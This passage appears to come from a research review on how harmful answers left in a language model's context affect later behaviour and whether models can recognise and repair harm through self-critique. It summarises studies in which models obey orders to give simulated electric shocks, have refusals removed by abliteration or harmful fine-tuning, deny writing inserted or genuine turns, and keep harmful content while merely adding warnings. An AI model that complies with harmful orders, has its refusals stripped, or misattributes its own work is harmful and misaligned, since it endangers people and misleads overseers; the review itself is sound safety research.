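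Shnaidman found that adding a block of trusted evidence worked well even with the whole conversation left in place. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the models chose the user's wrong answer in 4.3% of cases instead of 41.2%. He built the evidence from the benchmark's own reference answers, so the models were given something close to the solution. Even so, the result counts against the idea that text left in the context always determines the answer. Telling the models what was true worked much better than telling them to disregard a claim, which had little effect. This gives some support for supplying the right answer after a harmful output.

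### Keeping the model's hesitation in the record

Removing text from a conversation can also remove what was restraining the model. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapts Stanley Milgram's study, in which 65% of participants obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Eleven open models took the participant's role. Each time a simulated learner answered wrongly, a simulated experimenter told the model to press the next of twelve buttons. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in all.

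The model had to begin each reply with a word stating whether it had pressed the button or refused, and could then add a comment. Models often expressed distress while complying. The software kept these comments in the conversation in half the trials and removed them in the other half, leaving only the record of presses and refusals.

The published counts add up to 470 of 1,320 trials in which models gave the final shock without their comments, and 330 of 1,320 with them. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek-V3, at 66 of 120 trials against 8 of 120. Other models hardly changed, and Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in either condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy advise developers to keep a model's hesitation and reasoning in its history even when they shorten the rest to save space.

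This is the best evidence that comments written alongside a harmful act can make the next one less likely. It doesn't show that the harmful act itself should stay in the conversation, because the presses remained in the record in both conditions. The researchers suggest testing this by hiding the model's past actions, but they have not done so. They also report no significance tests. They have not yet counted how often the comments expressed distress, so it isn't certain that hesitation was what helped.

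Their experiment varied the harmful record in another way. In half the trials, the software pressed every second button in the model's name without consulting it. The combined counts for the final shock are:

| | Only the model's own presses | Every second press inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Comments kept | 126 of 660 (19%) | 204 of 660 (31%) |
| Comments removed | 215 of 660 (33%) | 255 of 660 (39%) |

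Inserting presses may make the model more likely to reach the end simply because it has fewer opportunities to refuse, rather than because harmful acts lead to more harm. A model that chooses only every second press has half as many opportunities. Suppose it has a 10% chance of refusing for good at each choice, whatever happened before. It would reach the end in 28% of trials with twelve choices and in 53% with six.

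Automatic deletion may also have removed refusals. The software discarded any reply that didn't follow the required format and asked again, so a model that refused in the wrong format could end up complying on the retry. For gpt-oss-120b, between 33% and 62% of replies were malformed, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think many of these were refusals but have not confirmed it. A system that deletes bad answers needs to be able to tell them from refusals.

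### When models disown inserted answers

Many of these experiments insert text that the model didn't write into its earlier turns, and some models can detect this. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts in which "their" earlier turns described seriously misaligned actions. When asked afterwards whether it had written those turns, Claude Opus 4.5 denied it in 88% of cases. The researchers couldn't measure how often the model would deny turns it had written, because they had no comparable transcripts of real misconduct by the same model.

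Their main experiment avoids the problem by using harmless preferences. If a model consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters, the researchers insert an answer in which it prefers blockbusters, then ask for its final choice. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the inserted answers that contradicted its preferences, depending on the insertion method, and never disowned an unaltered answer.

Models can also return to their usual view without identifying the inserted text. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised the text as foreign, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they reversed the view it expressed.

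Both reactions could make a harmful answer seem less damaging than it is. A model that gets a planted wifi answer and then refuses the flatmate request may have recovered from a lapse or ignored an answer that didn't resemble its own. Checking for explicit objections won't solve this, because models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned the replaced turns.

Asking models whether they wrote a turn is also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work in one set of programming transcripts, and hidden formatting marks changed how often models claimed a turn as theirs. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring models' recognition of their own output separately from changes in their behaviour.

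Replaying a model's own harmful answer avoids the difference in style, but the safest models rarely produce harmful answers, and the few they do produce may come from unusual requests.

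## Whether the model can still recognise the harm

Asking "what was harmful about that?" after the wifi answer only helps if the model can tell that the answer was harmful. Otherwise it will find nothing wrong, or object to something trivial. The same prompt may therefore help one model and have no effect on another, even if both complied with the original request just as readily.

Researchers disagree about how often models fail to recognise the harm in their own outputs. Some find that models which comply with harmful requests can usually still recognise the harm, so a prompt to reflect gives them a chance to act on it. Others think such prompts push a model towards more acceptable wording without making it identify the fault. Much of the evidence comes from small models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe.

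### Three ways of making a model unsafe

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, researchers at Indiana University took two open models that normally refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and made each unsafe in three ways.

- With supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate harmful answers.
- With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and earns more reward for the more harmful ones.
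- "Abliteration" needs no such training. The researchers edit the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal.

Reinforcement learning, supervised training and abliteration all brought the average harm score close to the maximum of 5. The researchers then asked the models to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The models trained with reinforcement learning judged the requests about as well as the original models did, but the supervised models did far worse. Abliteration hardly affected Llama's judgement and partly damaged Qwen's.

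In a separate test, the researchers put an instruction before each harmful request. It told the model to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether an answer would enable harm. The lowest possible score is 1, so the last column of the table gives the reduction in score as a share of the largest reduction possible.

| Model and training | Harm without reflection | Harm with reflection | Share of possible reduction |
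|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 | 58% |
| Qwen, supervised | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18% |
| Llama, supervised | 4.9 | 2.5 | 62% |

The paper describes the effect of reflection on the supervised models as negligible and attributes this to their loss of judgement. That fits the results for Qwen but not for Llama, where reflection reduced harm slightly more in the supervised model than in the one trained with reinforcement learning. The evidence for a contrast between the two training methods therefore comes mainly from Qwen, and the researchers report no repeat training runs.

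Damage to the supervised models' general abilities makes the comparison even harder. Llama's score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on school mathematics and from 68.3% to zero on a programming test. Its answers after reflection may have scored low partly because they were incoherent. But the same model scored 4.9 without the instruction, so incoherence can explain the drop only if the longer prompt made the answers less coherent.

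Supervised Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%, so it may have failed to follow the request to reflect without having lost its ability to recognise harm. The supervised training also used a learning rate a hundred times higher, so each step could change the weights much more. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the damage.

Judging a request is also easier than judging one's own conduct. In the published examples, the unsafe versions of Qwen generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. Several versions of Llama described themselves as more likely to comply than a typical assistant, but so did the original Llama, so this description is not evidence of tampering. The instruction to reflect came before the first answer, so none of these models had a harmful answer of its own to examine.

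### Recognition that survives training

Other research suggests that supervised training doesn't have to destroy a model's ability to recognise harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in the activations of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They found a direction for refusal in a similar way, but at a later position in the prompt.

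To check that the two directions do different things, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so that direction made the model sound as if it was refusing without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful.

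Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful examples. It began to accept harmful requests it had not seen before, yet the harmfulness measure for those requests barely changed. The harmful answers in the training examples came from the model itself, with its refusals suppressed, so training on them may have changed the model less than training on someone else's text would have. But excuses in a model's reasoning can lower how harmful it perceives a request to be, as in the self-jailbreaking experiments.

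Models can also keep much of their ability to recognise harm after losing much of their ability to produce it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero about one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000, choosing weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The models then complied with far fewer harmful requests, even under attacks that prevented them from refusing. They could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although they often refused to do so until the researchers supplied the start of an answer.

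An internal signal is of little use to a critique unless it affects what the model writes. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) show in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that this connection can be unreliable. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each on bad advice or unsafe work in one field, and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

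The copies trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet in ten attempts at each question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

The difference extended to the models' own answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed each copy one of its own harmful answers alongside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial copy picked its own answer 99% of the time, and the insecure-code copy did so 14% of the time. All six copies had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so whether a model identifies a harmful answer as one it would write depends on the subject of the training data as well as the training method.

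### Self-critique in four uncensored models

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* comes closer to the wifi example, because its models criticised harmful answers they had already given. The researchers used abliteration on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5, and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers, and used the critiques to rewrite them.

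The two Llama models improved most, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output produced no harmful revisions in several categories of request. Gemma and Qwen often failed to recognise the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, which might make it more dangerous. When Llama-3.1 failed, it often identified the problem but then added warnings to the harmful content without removing it, much as Claude did in the Barcelona audit.

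The researchers' explanation is that abliteration left the Llama models' moral judgement intact but disrupted it in the other two models. They tested all four on deciding whether an action is wrong, a task on which guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 73.7% | 71.8% |
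| Qwen2.5 | 73.7% | 53.7% |

Qwen's collapse fits the explanation, but Gemma still scored higher on this test than either Llama model after abliteration, even though it was among the worst at noticing harm in its own answers. The Llama model that was best at repairing its answers scored only 2.5 points higher than Qwen. The researchers suggest that reasoning before it answers may have helped this model more than its moral knowledge did.

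Gemma was also at a disadvantage. The other three models had a system prompt telling them to act as an ethical evaluator while writing the critique. Gemma doesn't support system prompts, and putting the instruction in the user's message made its answers more harmful, so it apparently wrote its critiques without the instruction.

Abliteration does not always damage Qwen this badly. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, the same version of Qwen fell only from 72.3% to 68.1% on the test of commonsense morality, so the damage evidently depends on how researchers carry out the edit.

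Qwen failed partly because of how the researchers asked the question. After abliteration, it said "no" almost every time they asked whether an action was wrong. On multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, it still chose correctly 82% of the time, down from 90%. A model like this might fail to criticise the wifi answer when asked an open question but pick the right option from a list of possible faults. An experiment with a single critique prompt can't distinguish a model that can no longer recognise harm from one that would recognise it if asked differently.

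### The claim that moral self-correction is superficial

A revised answer can be safer even if the model never identified the fault. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* that this is usually the case. They asked Mistral 7B, a model without safety training, to complete sentences without toxic language and to answer questions about stereotypes without bias. For the stereotype questions, they began with anti-bias instructions from Ganguli and colleagues. The instructions improved the answers, but they found little change inside the model.

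Their measure compares directions. We can treat a model's activations at one layer as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two arrows *a* and *b* is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the length of *a*. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

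For toxic language, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier and used its weights as the direction towards non-toxic text. Their scores range from 0 to 2, with lower scores better, which matches 1 − cos. In the later layers, the best score with self-correction was about 0.98 and the worst score was 1.03, so the cosine rose from about −0.03 to 0.02, a turn of about three degrees.

The researchers also looked separately at attention heads, which relate words to each other, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, the attention heads became less biased by this measure with repeated instructions, but the feed-forward layers became more biased than they had been without any instruction. The researchers infer that the instruction works as a shortcut, changing how the model connects the words but not the prejudice it has stored.

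The models' text gave them further evidence. One sentence reported that a goalkeeper had been suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". Asked to make it less toxic, the model kept the insult and added that many people had found the remark insensitive and that she had apologised. Revisions followed a similar course for 87% of 300 prompts. The equivalent for the wifi answer would be to keep recommending VeryEasyHack and add a paragraph about respecting the neighbours. (In the goalkeeper's case, a careful editor might also keep the insult, since it is what the news is about.)

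A change of three degrees may be bigger than it sounds. Mistral 7B's activations at each layer contain 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large is typically within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero. The change in cosine here is 0.05, about three times that.

The measure also doesn't track correct answers well. When the researchers put the correct answer in the instruction, the model's accuracy rose from about 64% to 100%, but the measure still found considerable bias in its activations. The improvement may have been superficial, as they argue, or the measure may be detecting the stereotype in the question, which the model has to read to answer.

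### How a prompt shifts a model's activations

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the change itself instead of the model's position before and after it. They calculated two arrows for each of six models with between 2.6 and 7 billion parameters:

shift = (average activation over the revised answer) − (average activation over the first answer)

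steering vector = (average activation over non-toxic texts) − (average activation over toxic texts)

The shift produced by a self-correction prompt pointed in roughly the same direction as the steering vector for non-toxic language, as expected if the prompt works by moving the model towards such language. When the prompt asked for a more toxic answer, the two pointed in opposing directions. Random vectors were almost unaligned with the shift (average cosine about 0.001), and a neutral request to make the answer more concise produced less alignment than the moral prompts. The result held when the researchers built the steering vector from a different collection of texts.

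An invented example shows how this can be true while the measure used for Mistral barely changes. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the second measures how non-toxic the text is, so the non-toxic direction is v = (0, 1). The first answer has the activation (10, −0.3) and the revision has (10, 0.2).

- First answer: cos = −0.3 / √(10² + 0.3²) ≈ −0.03, for a score of 1.03.
- Revision: cos = 0.2 / √(10² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.02, for a score of 0.98.
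- Shift: (10, 0.2) − (10, −0.3) = (0, 0.5), so cos = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

These are the same scores that the 2024 study reported, and the shift still points exactly towards non-toxic text, though in a real model it would also contain changes unrelated to toxicity. The large first number stands for everything else in the activation, such as topic and grammar, and it makes the shift look small when we compare whole activations. So the two studies are compatible, and a small change in position is poor evidence that nothing important has changed.

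Lee and colleagues also showed that the shift affects behaviour. They added the average shift to a model's activations while it wrote a first answer, with no request for correction in the context. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the full self-correction prompt did. However, the comparison favours this method because they used the best of many settings for each model.

That result supports part of the superficial view. In this experiment the model had no earlier answer to examine, so it can't have improved by finding a fault in one. Prompting it to revise may have much the same effect as telling it to be polite in the first place.

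One round of self-correction cut the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's text from 0.573 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three more rounds brought it only to 0.154. The model also moved just as easily the other way. When it started from harmless sentences, one request for toxic text raised the average from 0.017 to 0.778. The model is following instructions in both cases, and these figures are no evidence that a correction makes it resist the next harmful instruction.

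Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by giving Zephyr-7B repeated moral instructions. The model's activations settled into a less toxic state and its answers varied less. But when they inserted an immoral instruction in the second, fifth or eighth round, the activations immediately became much more toxic, regardless of the earlier moral instructions.

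For the flatmate request, this suggests that the internal effect of a critique might not last beyond the next message. But the test was harsher than the wifi conversation, because an explicit instruction to be immoral strongly opposes the correction, while the flatmate request only gives the model another chance to go wrong.

### The same words in someone else's message

A model may also recognise a fault in one place and miss it in another. In Tsui's experiments, models corrected errors in a user's message much more often than identical errors in their own text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" cut this gap by 89.3%. "Wait" carries no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to find it. Tsui also found the gap in larger commercial models, including a gap of 41.4% for Claude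 Sonnet 4.

Moving a false statement out of a model's own reasoning can also help the model reject it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a false statement in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then put the same statement, word for word, in a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory instead. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements made the model openly reject the statement significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, all in mathematics or logic.

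The models had often reached the right final answer despite the false step, without mentioning it. The new placement made them say that something was wrong but didn't make their final answers more accurate. Openly rejecting the step could still affect later behaviour, because the rejection would stay in the context, while silent reasoning might not.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models often rate a risky action as safer when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation. Researchers should therefore show the model its wifi answer as somebody else's before concluding that it can't recognise the harm.

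### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it. Li gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems each and tested them on the ones they got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected with the model's own guess at the location |
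|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its own errors. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it.

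The evidence for this pattern is weak, because DeepSeek's 16.7% correction rate means it fixed 5 errors out of 30. A model that corrected errors at GPT-3.5's rate would fix five or fewer out of 30 about 15% of the time by chance.

Safety training could plausibly leave a model that gives few harmful answers but is poor at criticising the ones it does give. A well-trained model refuses obviously harmful requests, so its harmful answers will tend to be responses to disguised or ambiguous ones. Whatever hid the harm when the model answered may also hide it when the model reviews the answer.

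Claude's results suggest that a model can fix a fault without first recognising it. Claude detected 15 of its errors and corrected 43, so it fixed at least 28 that it had failed to flag when Li asked about them separately. It probably solved the problems again and got some of them right. A model could likewise replace its wifi answer with a refusal on a second attempt without working out what was wrong with the first.

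Li measured detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% detection rate could therefore partly reflect a tendency to call answers wrong, whether or not they are.

Telling models where the error was didn't reliably help them correct it. Li reports that all the models did worse when given their own guesses at the location, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 5 corrections to 8. The guesses may have been wrong. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could fix an error once they knew where it was but couldn't find it themselves.

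Gemma and Qwen often failed to detect harmful answers. Llama-3.1 detected them but failed to repair them. Some models in Kim and Cho's experiments failed in the same way, describing the problem correctly and then writing another harmful answer.

Finding exactly where the fault lies matters less for repairing a harmful answer than for repairing a calculation, because a model that recognises its answer as harmful can discard it and refuse. Finding the fault could matter more for the model's later behaviour, since a critique of only the made-up app doesn't apply to the flatmate request.
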